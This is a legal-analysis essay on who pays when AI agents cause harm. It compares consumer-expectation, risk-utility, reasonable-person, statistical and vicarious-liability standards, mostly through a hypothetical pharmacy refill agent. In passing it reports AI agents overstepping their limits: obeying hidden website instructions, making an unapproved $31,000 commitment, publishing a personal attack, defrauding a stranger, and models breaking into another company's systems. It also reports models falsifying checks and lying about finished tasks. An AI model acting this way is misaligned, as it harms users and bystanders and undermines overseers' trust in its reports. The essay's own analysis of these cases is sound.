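| What the agent does | Consumer expectations | Risk-utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends the wrong drug, and only Fix B would have prevented it | Probably defective | Not defective |
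| Misses a rare drug interaction that Fix A would have caught | The test may not apply | Defective |
| Obeys a hidden instruction on a malicious website, a weakness that users know about and a cheap filter would fix | Probably not defective | Defective |
| Harms a bystander while doing what its user wants, and a cheap safeguard would have prevented it | Possibly not defective, if the court considers only buyers' expectations | Defective |

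In California a plaintiff can choose whichever test is more favourable, so a developer has to be ready for both. The choice will matter more as developers install the cheap fixes. Once the refill agent has Fix A, its developer probably owes nothing under the risk-utility test for the three remaining injuries, and the patients bear a loss of $3 million. Under the consumer expectations test, the developer might have to pay for all three. But it would install Fix A and leave out Fix B under either test, because that costs it the least, so the number of injuries in this example would be the same.

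## Comparing the agent with a careful person

Several scholars want courts to judge an AI agent's behaviour much as they would judge a person doing the same work. A court could ask whether a careful person would have made the same error, or whether the agent causes harm more often than people do. The refill agent passes the second test, with 8 injuries to the pharmacists' 20. But it could still fail the first test each time it injures someone, because a careful pharmacist doesn't hand over the wrong sedative. Judging an agent one error at a time can therefore hold it to a stricter standard than most of product law would.

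### One error or the error rate

The case-by-case standard is ordinary negligence applied to what the agent did, so a momentary slip counts against it however good its record is.

The statistical standard compares how often the agent causes harm with how often people doing the same task cause the same harm (the human baseline). The result applies to the agent as a whole, so if the refill agent passes, none of the 8 patients recovers damages, whatever went wrong in their case.

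Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, and William Widen, a law professor, argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that the law leaves no room for the statistical standard. They point out that forty years of perfect driving don't excuse someone who runs a red light while drunk, and that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They would apply the same rule to a computer driver that halves road deaths.

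They are right about how courts treat people, but it is less obvious that courts should treat software the same way. A court rarely knows how often a particular pharmacist makes mistakes, while a developer may know its agent's error rate quite precisely. A person who slips could have paid more attention, whereas an agent that errs once in a million refills may have been working normally. But doing one's best has been no defence to negligence since *Vaughan v. Menlove*.

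The refill example shows how much the choice matters. The table gives what the developer would owe each year at $1 million per injury:

| Standard | The agent as it is (8 injuries) | With Fix A (3 injuries) | With Fix A and Fix B (2 injuries) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical, compared with pharmacists | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Risk-utility test | $5 million to $8 million | Nothing | Nothing |
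| Case-by-case | Up to $8 million | Up to $3 million | Up to $2 million |

The case-by-case figures are maximums because a careful pharmacist would have made some of the same mistakes, for example by trusting a doctor's wrong prescription.

Once the developer has installed Fix A, the case-by-case standard is stricter than the risk-utility test. The developer has made every improvement worth its cost and still has to pay when the agent does something a careful pharmacist wouldn't. The patient's case is also simpler, because a pharmacist can testify that a careful colleague would have checked the label, and nobody has to design a better model.

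The case-by-case standard is not always stricter. If the agent misses a rare drug interaction that a careful pharmacist would also have missed, it passes the case-by-case standard, but it would fail the risk-utility test if a cheap fix would have caught the interaction. For simple mistakes like sending the wrong drug, the consumer-expectations test could be just as strict as the case-by-case standard.

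### Abbott's reasonable computer

Law professor Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) proposed using both comparisons, one after the other. Abbott objects that courts judge people by negligence but hold suppliers of machines strictly liable for the same kind of injury. This difference discourages companies from replacing people with machines, even when the machines are safer.

Abbott illustrates the idea with three accidents:

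- A crane operator misjudges where to put down a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by.
- A crane tips over in normal use and lands on a passer-by.
- A crane run by a computer misjudges where to put down a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by.

According to Abbott, the law now treats the computer's mistake like the crane tipping over, since both involve a defective product. Abbott thinks the computer's mistake is more like the operator's, because the computer was doing the operator's job and failed in the same way.

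Under the proposal, the supplier would first have to prove that its computer is probably safer on average than a person. If it succeeded, the court would ask whether the computer's act was negligent, not whether the supplier had designed the computer badly. If it failed, strict liability would still apply. The supplier would pay any damages in either case. The rule would cover only work that a person could reasonably do, so it would apply to a robotaxi's driving software but not to its engine.

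The first step depends only on the overall average. If self-driving cars had fewer crashes than people in total but hit white cars more often, Abbott would still apply negligence to a crash with a white car. Software that reads medical scans better than doctors overall but is worse at finding lung cancer would also qualify for negligence, though its supplier would probably lose a case whenever a doctor should have found the tumour. Strict liability would return if a supplier predicted one death every 200 million miles and plaintiffs showed that the real figure was one every 50 million.

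Abbott defends weaker liability with an example in which a person and a computer each drive 10 billion miles. The person causes 100 deaths and the computer, which is ten times safer, causes 10, for a total of 110. Making the computer another ten times safer would reduce the total to 101, while replacing the person with a second copy of the existing computer would reduce it to 20. Abbott therefore thinks it can be worth giving up some of the incentive to improve machines if more people switch to them.

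This assumes that negligence would be easier on suppliers. It would be if courts held them liable for every accident, but most American courts apply the risk-utility test to designs. With Fix A installed, the refill developer owes nothing under that test and up to $3 million under Abbott's test. The developer would have no reason to prove that its agent is safer than a pharmacist, because doing so would subject it to a stricter test. In Abbott's own view, victims can demand careful conduct "regardless of how well a computer tortfeasor may have been designed".

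### The computer driver

In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen propose a simpler rule for self-driving cars. The law would treat the software as a "Computer Driver", and a jury could find it negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired person would have in similar circumstances. The manufacturer wouldn't first need to prove anything about the software's average safety, and a good average safety record wouldn't help the manufacturer's defense.

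In one of Koopman and Widen's examples, a manufacturer tells customers to take a nap while the car drives. The car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A human driver who did this would almost certainly be negligent, since breaking a traffic law without an excuse normally counts as a breach of duty. Koopman and Widen would find the computer negligent too and hold the manufacturer responsible. They would also set a period during any handover when the person taking the wheel can't be found partly at fault.

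Supporters' main practical argument for comparing the agent with a careful person is the cost of proving a claim. In a 2023 blog post, *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, Koopman argues that product liability shouldn't be the only remedy for everyday crashes. A victim may need experts to examine the software to prove a design defect, but may need only a witness or a video to prove that the car ran a red light.

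Whether the law calls the software a driver also matters for American politics, because the federal government regulates vehicle equipment while states regulate drivers and decide most liability questions. Widen and Koopman (2023) worry in *Winning the Imitation Game* that responsibility for liability rules would gradually shift to the federal government once equipment replaces the driver. A statute that calls the software a driver would keep that responsibility with the states.

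The idea works especially well for driving because traffic laws set out in detail what a careful driver does. Rane (2024) argues more broadly in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that the standard can guide AI behaviour wherever people have set the norms. Pharmacists also work under detailed rules, so the refill agent would be fairly easy to judge. An agent that negotiates contracts would be harder to judge because careful negotiators disagree about how much to reveal and when to walk away.

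### Diamantis's combined average

In *Reasonable AI* (2025), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis defines negligence purely statistically. An AI system would be negligent if its injury rate were higher than the combined rate for all the people and AI systems doing the same thing. Diamantis thinks comparing the system only with people would be too lenient, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. Comparing it only with other AI systems often won't work because there are too few of them.

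When there is only one AI system, the combined rate gives the same answer as a comparison with people. An average of two rates always lies between them, so an agent that is safer than people is also safer than the average. The combined rate becomes more demanding when safer rivals arrive. Suppose a rival refill agent causes 3 injuries per 10 million refills:

| Refills by pharmacists | Refills by the agent | Refills by the rival | Combined injuries per 10 million refills | Is the agent negligent, with 8? |
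| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 10 million | none | 14 | No |
| 10 million | 10 million | 10 million | 10.3 | No |
| 10 million | 10 million | 40 million | 6.7 | Yes |

The agent is the same in every row, but it becomes negligent because a rival sells more copies. Diamantis considers it an advantage that the standard rises as AI improves, and says it would encourage companies to release "all and only algorithms that make us safer overall". That doesn't quite follow, because in the last row the rule penalises the agent both where it replaces the rival and makes patients less safe, and where it replaces a pharmacist and still makes them safer.

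A bigger problem is that the rule can excuse a developer for skipping a cheap precaution. In the first two rows the developer owes nothing, even though leaving out Fix A is plainly careless under the Hand formula. Diamantis's rule would encourage developers to stay ahead of the average, but a developer already well ahead would have little legal reason to improve.

### Careful and competent drivers in Britain

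Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which authorised self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The principles guide decisions about which vehicles may use the roads, not about who pays after a crash. But the phrase is already the legal benchmark for judging human drivers, according to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a government research page.

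The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart had considered three possible standards in their review of self-driving vehicles:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who responded agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use.

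In June 2026, the Department for Transport published draft principles in a consultation called *Automated vehicles* (2026). The department proposes the careful and competent driver as the minimum standard. It considers this higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. A draft United Nations regulation, which could take effect in early 2027, uses nearly the same words.

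The department considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. There are too few self-driving vehicles in Britain to produce statistically significant results, accident rates differ between types of road, and some police data is unreliable. Collision figures also arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a new vehicle.

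The draft instead lists ten principles, most of which describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards and driving predictably. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, which would compare automated lane-keeping systems with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

Britain would still use statistics once vehicles are on the road, because the minister must report every year on how safe they have been. Under the draft, any comparison should be with sober, attentive, law-abiding human drivers in similar places and conditions. The vehicles should also not disproportionately increase the risk to any one group of road users. The consultation was due to close on 9 September, and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

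Testing behaviour before release and measuring accidents afterwards seems sensible, but the testing assumes that anyone or anything that passes can also handle easier tasks that weren't tested. That assumption is safer for people than for machines. A driving examiner who watches a learner handle junctions and roundabouts for forty minutes can assume that the learner can also recognise a lorry. An AI system might pass the same test and then fail at something so easy that nobody thought to check it.

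### Mistakes no competent person would make

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested AI models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. Most of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

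The gap between 97% and 86% suggests that many of the errors are slips, because a model that answers correctly and then gets a close variant wrong was at least capable of the right answer. Slips also add up over repeated work. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each independent try would get five in a row right only about 86% of the time.

These percentages probably overstate how often an agent would fail at ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that some model had already got wrong. A pharmacy would also have other checks in place. Still, the results make it plausible that an agent could beat pharmacists on average but occasionally confuse two labels that any pharmacist could tell apart.

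The statistical standard works badly for such an agent. Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving cars that halve road deaths, except that every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Both fleets would easily beat the human baseline. Few people would call either fleet careful, and each pattern suggests a specific fault that the manufacturer could look for.

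A court could respond by calculating separate rates for separate groups, as the British draft does to some extent. But somebody has to choose the groups. With enough groups, almost any agent will do worse than people in at least one, and if each accident gets its own group, the statistical standard is the same as the case-by-case standard.

The case-by-case standard immediately gives the right result for the school bus and the stop sign, since no careful driver would have done either. It seems overstated to say, as critics usually do, that this standard holds the developer liable for the agent's strange new mistakes but gives no credit for the ordinary human mistakes it avoids. If pharmacies already have to pay for most of the 20 injuries that pharmacists cause, switching to the agent reduces the total bill to at most $8 million. The credit comes from the avoided claims, and a developer can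 charge pharmacies more for an agent that saves them money.

### The baseline problem

Ramakrishnan's most important objection to judging an AI system by human error rates is that the comparison can become circular. Suppose nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness. If the model got a diagnosis wrong, a court would compare its error rate with theirs. But their error rate would be mostly the model's own, so the model could hardly ever be worse than the baseline. Ramakrishnan concludes that the comparison will become less plausible as professionals rely more on AI.

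A court could avoid the circle by using doctors' records from before they had the model. That would work for a few years, but eventually the old figures would describe different patients, drugs and equipment, and doctors who had used the model for a decade might no longer be able to work without it. Diamantis's combined average doesn't help either if everybody uses the same system, because the model would again be compared mostly with itself.

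Judging each case separately only partly solves the problem. A court can ask whether a careful doctor would have missed this tumour without knowing anybody's error rate. But if careful doctors now accept the model's answer, they would have missed it too. The danger is greatest in medicine because of how much weight courts give to medical custom.

Ramakrishnan's other major objection is that general-purpose agents often have no natural comparison group. In one hypothetical, an AI assistant that runs a smart home malfunctions and the house burns down. In another, someone asks a coding agent to build a replacement for TikTok, and the agent publishes a site containing illegal pornography that it made. No group of people does either job in the same way, so there is no human error rate for comparison. Comparing the agent with other agents raises further questions, such as whether they must use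 the same type of model, amount of computing power or additional software.

This is a strong objection to the statistical standard and a weaker one to the case-by-case standard. A jury doesn't need the accident rate of human house-managers to decide that a careful person wouldn't leave an empty oven on all night. It would have more trouble with tasks that no person could do, such as checking a million records in an hour. A careful person would have refused or taken months, and neither fact helps the jury much in deciding how many mistakes are acceptable.

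Ramakrishnan also doubts that it makes sense to call a model negligent when it produces an answer without any intelligible reasoning. Abbott would reply that only a computer's actions matter to the victim, not its "thinking". Courts have taken roughly that view of people since *Vaughan*, so this objection seems less serious than the others.

Even where a comparison group exists, it is hard to measure fairly. Koopman and Widen describe a new self-driving car that operates on quiet city streets in good weather, while the average human driver has a twelve-year-old car and sometimes drives in snow. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest, so a careless choice of roads could make a mediocre system look excellent. A new car's automatic emergency brakes could also hide that the computer drives worse than a person would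 in the same car.

Rare injuries are slow to measure too. Pharmacists in the refill example cause 2 serious injuries per million refills. A new agent would need to complete about 1.5 million refills without a serious injury before its developer could be 95% confident that it was safer, because pharmacists would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. The refill agent is safer than pharmacists, but it would still have only about a 30% chance. Abbott's supplier could therefore have an agent that is safer than the pharmacists it replaces and be unable to prove it when the first patient sues.

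### Holding people to the machine's standard

Abbott would eventually reverse the comparison, so that once computers are safer than people and practical to use, courts would judge people by what a computer would have done. Everybody would then be held to a standard they might be unable to meet, like Holmes's hasty and awkward person.

For example, a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles an hour, and the driver can't stop in time. Today the driver might not be liable if a reasonable driver couldn't have stopped either. Under Abbott's rule, the child's family could show that the same car under computer control stops in about 100 feet, and the driver would have to pay. People could still drive, but they would be liable for harm that a computer would have avoided.

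The rule wouldn't apply if no suitable computer existed or if the defendant couldn't get one. It also wouldn't apply if the computer cost too much, as with a perfectly safe car priced at $1 million, or if there was another overriding reason not to use it, such as a law requiring a human operator.

A less radical version would keep the reasonable person standard and ask whether that person would have let the computer drive. Abbott rejects this because people sometimes do better than machines. Suppose self-driving cars are ten times safer than human drivers in general but only half as safe on ice, and a careful driver skids on black ice. If the court asks whether she should have been using the generally safer system, she loses, even though driving herself was the better choice there. If it asks what the computer would have done on the ice, she probably wins.

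But the same reasoning could excuse people who were careless. If computers often fail to detect white cars, a driver who hits a white car while looking at a phone could argue that a computer would have hit it too. Courts could prevent this by holding people to whichever standard is higher in the circumstances, the careful person's or the computer's.

Abbott proposes that courts eventually judge computers against other computers as well, for example by comparing an Audi's stopping distance with a Volvo's. The benchmark could be industry custom, the industry average or the safest system, and Abbott doesn't choose between them. The choice matters because using the safest system as the benchmark could make every developer but one negligent.

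### The "Reasonable Agent"

*Acting with AI* proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that doesn't depend on error rates. It defines the developer's duty of care by four features an agent should have:

- **Constraint verification:** checking that an action stays within the limits the user set.
- **Epistemic transparency:** making clear how reliable its information is.
- **Runtime grounding:** confirming the plan with the user as the work proceeds.
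- **Forensic logging:** keeping records that let investigators reconstruct what happened.

One of the paper's cases shows why these might help. In 2026 Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers that he couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. There is no useful human baseline for agents that arrange speaking slots overnight, but an agent that had to confirm large commitments would have waited until morning for his approval.

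The four features give developers clearer instructions than "be as careful as a person" does. They help less with slips, since the refill agent could check its limits, keep perfect logs and still misread a label. They also don't specify how often an agent should stop and ask. An agent that confirmed every purchase would be safe but not very useful, so a court would still need to decide which commitments require approval. The obvious way to decide is to ask what a careful human assistant would have checked before agreeing to spend $31,000.

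## Treating the agent as an employee

Some scholars want courts to extend to AI agents the rule of vicarious liability, which makes employers pay for their employees' torts. A pharmacy chain would be liable for its refill agent as it is for its pharmacists. The rule would help victims of fraud and a few other harms that negligence law mostly leaves uncompensated. But it doesn't cover software now, it has its own gaps, and it isn't obvious who the agent's employer would be.

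### The strict part of the person standard

A victim can make an employer pay by proving that the employee committed a tort within the scope of employment. The employer's own care doesn't matter. Under the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, an act is outside the scope if it belongs to an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A delivery driver who hits a cyclist after stopping for coffee is probably still within the scope, but one who does so after driving fifty miles to see a friend is not. Lawyers call the short deviation a detour and the long one a frolic, a distinction that goes back to the English case *Joel v. Morison* (1834).

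So the person standard is already strict for employers. In the refill example, a chain whose pharmacists cause 20 injuries a year could owe up to $20 million.

Now suppose the chain replaces them with the agent, with Fix A installed. The agent causes 3 injuries, but because software isn't an employee, the chain owes nothing unless it was careless in choosing or supervising the agent. The chain's potential bill falls by $20 million, of which $17 million is for injuries that no longer happen. The patients now bear the other $3 million unless they can recover it from the developer, which they probably can't under the risk-utility test. Switching therefore reduces the chain's liability by more than it reduces the harm to patients. This seems to be the best reason to extend vicarious liability to agents.

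### Employees, animals and children

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, reaches the same conclusion by comparing analogies. Each would bring a different rule with it:

| If the law treated the AI agent like | The person in charge would pay |
| --- | --- |
| A wild animal | For harm typical of that kind of animal, without fault |
| A pet dog | Without fault, but only after learning that the dog was dangerous |
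| A child | Only for careless supervision |
| An employee | Without fault, if the employee committed a tort at work |

Lior argues that AI systems are hard to sort into wild and tame, and that animals and children, unlike software, don't exist to carry out human purposes. Children also grow up to answer for themselves. Lior thinks victims who can prove a product defect should still do so, but that product law suits fridges better than software that behaves unpredictably. Lior compares an AI system most closely to an employee who has no money, because the victim needs someone else to pay. Lior thinks making the employer pay would compensate victims while letting the industry continue to develop.

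This shows that the employee is a better analogy than the others, but not that it is a good one. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object that agency law manages people through incentives. A disloyal human agent can lose the job or face a lawsuit, and a loyal one can claim back expenses. These incentives don't affect software, so they would use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, for example by limiting which services an agent can reach. But vicarious liability works mainly by putting pressure on the employer, and companies respond to that pressure.

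### What agency law says about computer programs

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. An AI agent doesn't qualify. In *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, Powell notes that the 2006 restatement of agency law says a computer program can't act as a principal or an agent, and calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The restatement limits this view to programs available "at present", and Powell argues that the law should now recognise autonomous systems as persons for this purpose.

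Calling the agent an instrument removes the strict part of the person standard. A shop must pay if its cashier carelessly injures a customer, even if the shop itself wasn't at fault. But a till can't commit a tort, so if its drawer breaks a customer's finger, the shop generally pays only if it was careless itself. Legislators could change this without making software a legal person, by requiring a company to pay whenever its agent does something that would be a tort if an employee did it.

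Agency law could still be a useful guide to what an agent was allowed to do. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who must get a document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant may choose a $150 courier over the $75 post, because a reasonable person would believe that the boss had agreed to it. A human assistant in the Davos case could hardly have believed that the boss had agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship.

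### Frauds, databases and forgotten warnings

Ramakrishnan gives several examples in which vicarious liability leads to odd results. In one, a user sends an agent to buy party supplies. While browsing, the agent gets into an unrelated exchange with a stranger and cheats them out of money. If the fraud had helped the agent buy the supplies, a court might consider it part of the job. Because it didn't, Ramakrishnan thinks a court would have to stretch the doctrine a long way to make the user or the developer pay.

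The reasons for excusing employers from liability for frolics are weaker for AI agents, though. Employers shouldn't have to insure their employees' private lives, and the victim can at least sue the employee. An AI agent has no private life and no money to pay a judgment. Treating everything it does as part of the job would be new law, but the rule would be simple for a legislature to write.

*Acting with AI* proposes that when an agent abandons its task, responsibility should shift from the user to the developer, who would be strictly liable under product law. That would help someone with a physical injury but do less for the stranger, because American product law mainly covers harm to people and property.

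The limits of an agent's job can also be unclear. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on them after they rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to comments and blog, and had not read the post before it was published. Nobody had asked for an attack, but blogging was part of the agent's work and the post arose from a dispute about that work. If an employee had written it, a court could well have held the employer liable.

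Vicarious liability is also hard to apply once a model leaves its developer's control. Suppose a user downloads an open model, and it falsely calls a man a convicted arsonist. The model is no longer working for its developer. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a charity that gives a young person job training but isn't liable for torts the trainee later commits while working for someone else.

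In another example, a model wrongly tells a user that a mushroom is edible. If the model made up the answer, a court could call it negligent, like a professional who invents facts. But if the model found the answer in a database that its developer supplied, the court would have to ask whether the model was right to trust the database. If it was, then it took due care, and Ramakrishnan finds it absurd that the developer would not be vicariously liable despite having supplied the bad information.

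In the last example, a user tells one of two models on a website things that suggest a risk of suicide. A week later, the user asks the other model for the heights of nearby buildings, and it answers. The second model never received the warning, so it wasn't careless. If the same model had received the warning and then given the heights, the developer could be liable. Ramakrishnan argues that liability should depend on whether the developer should have watched for such warnings and acted on them across all its models, not on which model the user talked to.

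These results are strange, but they also occur in human workplaces. If a pharmacy chain gives its pharmacists a reference book with a misprinted dose, a pharmacist who reasonably relies on it isn't careless. If a patient tells one pharmacist about an allergy, and a second pharmacist who has no way of knowing about it hands over the drug, perhaps neither was careless. The patient can still sue the chain for its own negligence in supplying the book or failing to keep records. So the examples are good reasons to keep ordinary negligence alongside vicarious liability, but weaker reasons to reject vicarious liability.

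Another of Ramakrishnan's objections applies even if victims can use both. A developer that wants to stop people misusing a model's hacking skills could train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or it could verify users' identities and give approved users a version that helps freely. Even if identity checks prevented more harm, vicarious liability would push the developer towards training the model to refuse, because a model that helps despite warning signs would look negligent. A court could reduce this problem by asking what a careful person would do after someone else had checked the customer's identity, but probably couldn't eliminate it.

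### Fraud, false imprisonment and emotional harm

The main advantage of vicarious liability is that it covers harms to people's money, liberty and feelings, for which a careless developer would often not be liable in negligence.

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on an audit that accountants had carelessly prepared. Judge Cardozo had earlier held Buick liable to drivers it never dealt with, but he refused to hold the accountants liable to a lender with whom they had no special relationship. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts saying clever things about the market. Someone who buys shares on the parrot's advice has no claim against the trader. The careless developer of a fraudulent agent is in much the same position as the trader.

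The result would be different if a salesperson had committed the fraud at work, because fraud is a tort in its own right and the employer would have to pay. Applying vicarious liability to AI agents would give their victims the same claim.

Treating the agent as an employee would also help a shopper whom a security agent locks inside a store without good reason. Most courts require intent for false imprisonment, so the shopper usually can't sue a developer that only failed to test the agent. The store would probably be liable if a human guard had done the same thing.

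Claims for emotional harm are similarly limited. Negligence law allows them in a few situations, such as when someone sees a close relative killed. In 2011 a New Jersey court rejected a claim by vegetarians who were distressed after a restaurant served them meat. A child whom a chatbot draws into sexual conversations may therefore have no negligence claim for severe distress, although an adult who drew a child into such conversations could be liable for an intentional tort. Courts often hold that employees' sexual misconduct is outside the scope of employment, but that is harder to argue for a chatbot whose whole job is conversation.

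All of this depends on whether software can act intentionally. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that today's AI agents don't have intentions as people do, so laws that depend on intent might let someone escape liability. Ramakrishnan replies that an agent that pursues goals has intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. The law firm Jones Walker describes a similar argument by Gervais and Nay, who point out that courts infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds.

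Treating the agent as an employee seems right when it lies to a customer to get money. It works less well when the agent gets its facts wrong, because an honest mistake isn't fraud even when a person makes it. Vicarious liability also wouldn't apply to a testing company that missed the agent's tendency to lie or a supplier that provided bad training data, since neither is the agent's employer. Ramakrishnan therefore prefers to fill these gaps by expanding negligence law.

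### How courts have treated companies that use AI

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) involved a mistake of this kind. The airline's chatbot promised Jake Moffatt a discount for bereaved travellers that Air Canada did not want to give. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and made the airline pay for its own negligence in not taking reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, rather than holding it vicariously liable. Moffatt could recover lost money because he was Air Canada's customer, a relationship a stranger would not have had. California has since barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy alone as a defence.

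In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that Workday's software had discriminated against him while screening applicants for many employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday, the company rather than its software, was the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates. The judge based the ruling on discrimination statutes and did not decide whether any discrimination had happened.

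The most important recent ruling is the Ninth Circuit's August 2026 decision in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, so the appeals court had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers.

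At the hearing, one judge suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then accessed Amazon, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. The court decided instead that the user was accessing Amazon. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and lifted the order (McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (FindLaw 2026).

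The decision fits the restatement's view of programs but gives little guidance on who pays when an agent causes an accident. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does. It also relied on the assistant running in a browser on the user's own computer. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that agents increasingly run on their developers' servers, where the same reasoning might make the developer the one who enters. Wu would instead ask on whose behalf the agent was acting.

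The ruling may also expose users to lawsuits. If the user is the one accessing Amazon, the user may be the one Amazon can sue, as the law professor Eric Goldman notes in comments on McCarthy's post.

### Who is the employer?

Courts usually identify an employer by asking who controls how the work is done. Someone who specifies only the result has hired an independent contractor, and generally isn't liable for the contractor's torts. *Acting with AI* argues that users are often in this position, because they say what they want and the agent works out how to do it. In the Davos case, the developer or deployer could therefore be responsible for letting the agent make large commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. A user who had knowingly given it blanket authority to sign contracts could share responsibility.

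Under the contractor rule, the victim can normally still sue the contractor. An AI agent can't pay damages, so the rule is fair only if the developer or deployer is liable in the agent's place.

The person who controls an agent may not be the person whose errand it is running. The Australian's agent was running his errand when it allegedly took someone else's place in the gym class, but he probably had little control over how it did so. Control seems the better test of a consumer's liability, because consumers can't inspect or redesign the agents they use. A user who knew that the agent was breaking into the booking system could still be liable for his own conduct.

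A business that deploys an agent is the most natural employer. The pharmacy chain decides what work the refill agent does, profits from it, and would have been liable for the pharmacists the agent replaced. An injured patient also knows which pharmacy supplied the pills but may not know who trained the model. But the developer controls more of the agent's behaviour, through training and updates, so the control test could make the developer the employer instead.

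Courts could hold both the developer and the pharmacy liable and let them divide the cost by contract. A large chain could probably insist that the developer reimburse it for the agent's mistakes. A pharmacist who owns one shop would have to accept the developer's standard terms, and might pay for errors that only the developer could have prevented.

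## Judging the developer's own care

A developer is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable developer would in training, testing, securing, releasing or monitoring a model. This is the ordinary rule for companies, and it applies to the developer's conduct rather than the agent's. Ramakrishnan thinks it should be the main rule for AI, with two changes that would help victims. Those changes might matter in cases like one from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. By its own account, OpenAI missed warning signs and didn't run its monitoring system on the test, so it looks careless, but the company it harmed might still have trouble suing for negligence.

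### What a careful developer does

Developers train modern models partly by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program grades the result, and training reinforces whatever scored well. If the model scores well by cheating, it learns to cheat. Ramakrishnan cites a May 2026 report by the evaluation organisation METR, in which AI companies said they had seen models falsify checks and lie about having finished tasks. A developer that looks only at the scores is therefore ignoring a known risk.

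Before release, a careful developer tests what the model can do and how often it misbehaves. If a chatbot sometimes encourages users' suicidal thoughts, the developer can measure how often this happens and train the model to do it less. But tests can easily miss some of a model's abilities, and outsiders often find more later by training it a little further or building better software around it. A careful developer should probably leave a safety margin for abilities its tests missed.

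How a developer releases a model affects how much the developer can fix afterwards. Most leading developers keep their models' weights private and let people use the models only through a website or a programming interface. They can then watch for misuse, cut off dangerous users and correct faults. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control permanently, and people with modest technical skills can remove the safeguards.

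That doesn't make open release careless in itself. Open release lets outside researchers study the model closely and may stop a few companies from dominating the market, and a jury should count those benefits. Developers can also release a model in stages. Anthropic gave a powerful recent model to a limited group first, including organisations that look after critical infrastructure.

For the refill agent's two fixes, negligence leads to much the same result as the risk-utility test, because a careful developer would install Fix A and could leave out Fix B. Decisions about testing are harder. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new version of the agent has a hidden fault that is cheap to fix but would otherwise injure five patients, causing $1 million of harm to each. A test costs $200,000 and has a 40% chance of catching the fault if it exists. The expected benefit of the test is 20% ×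 40% × $5 million, or $400,000, which is more than its cost, so skipping it is careless under the Hand formula.

An injured patient could still lose. The injury shows that the fault existed, but the test had only a 40% chance of catching it, so the patient can't prove that skipping the test "more likely than not" caused the injury. The lost-chance rule that Herbosch borrows from medical malpractice would give the patient 40% of the damages. If the developer kept a copy of the faulty version, an expert might be able to run the skipped test on it to see whether it catches the fault.

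### The case for negligence as the main rule

Ramakrishnan argues for negligence partly because it can apply to thefts, free releases and internal uses of models, which product liability often doesn't cover. Negligence is also flexible, which matters for models that can do almost any kind of work and cause almost any kind of harm.

The rest of the argument is about benefits that developers can't charge for. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal the money. If developers had to pay for all misuse, the model's developer would owe the victim. But the developer earns only a fee from each student, while much of the value of the lessons goes to the students and their employers. The developer might therefore stop offering lessons that do far more good than harm.

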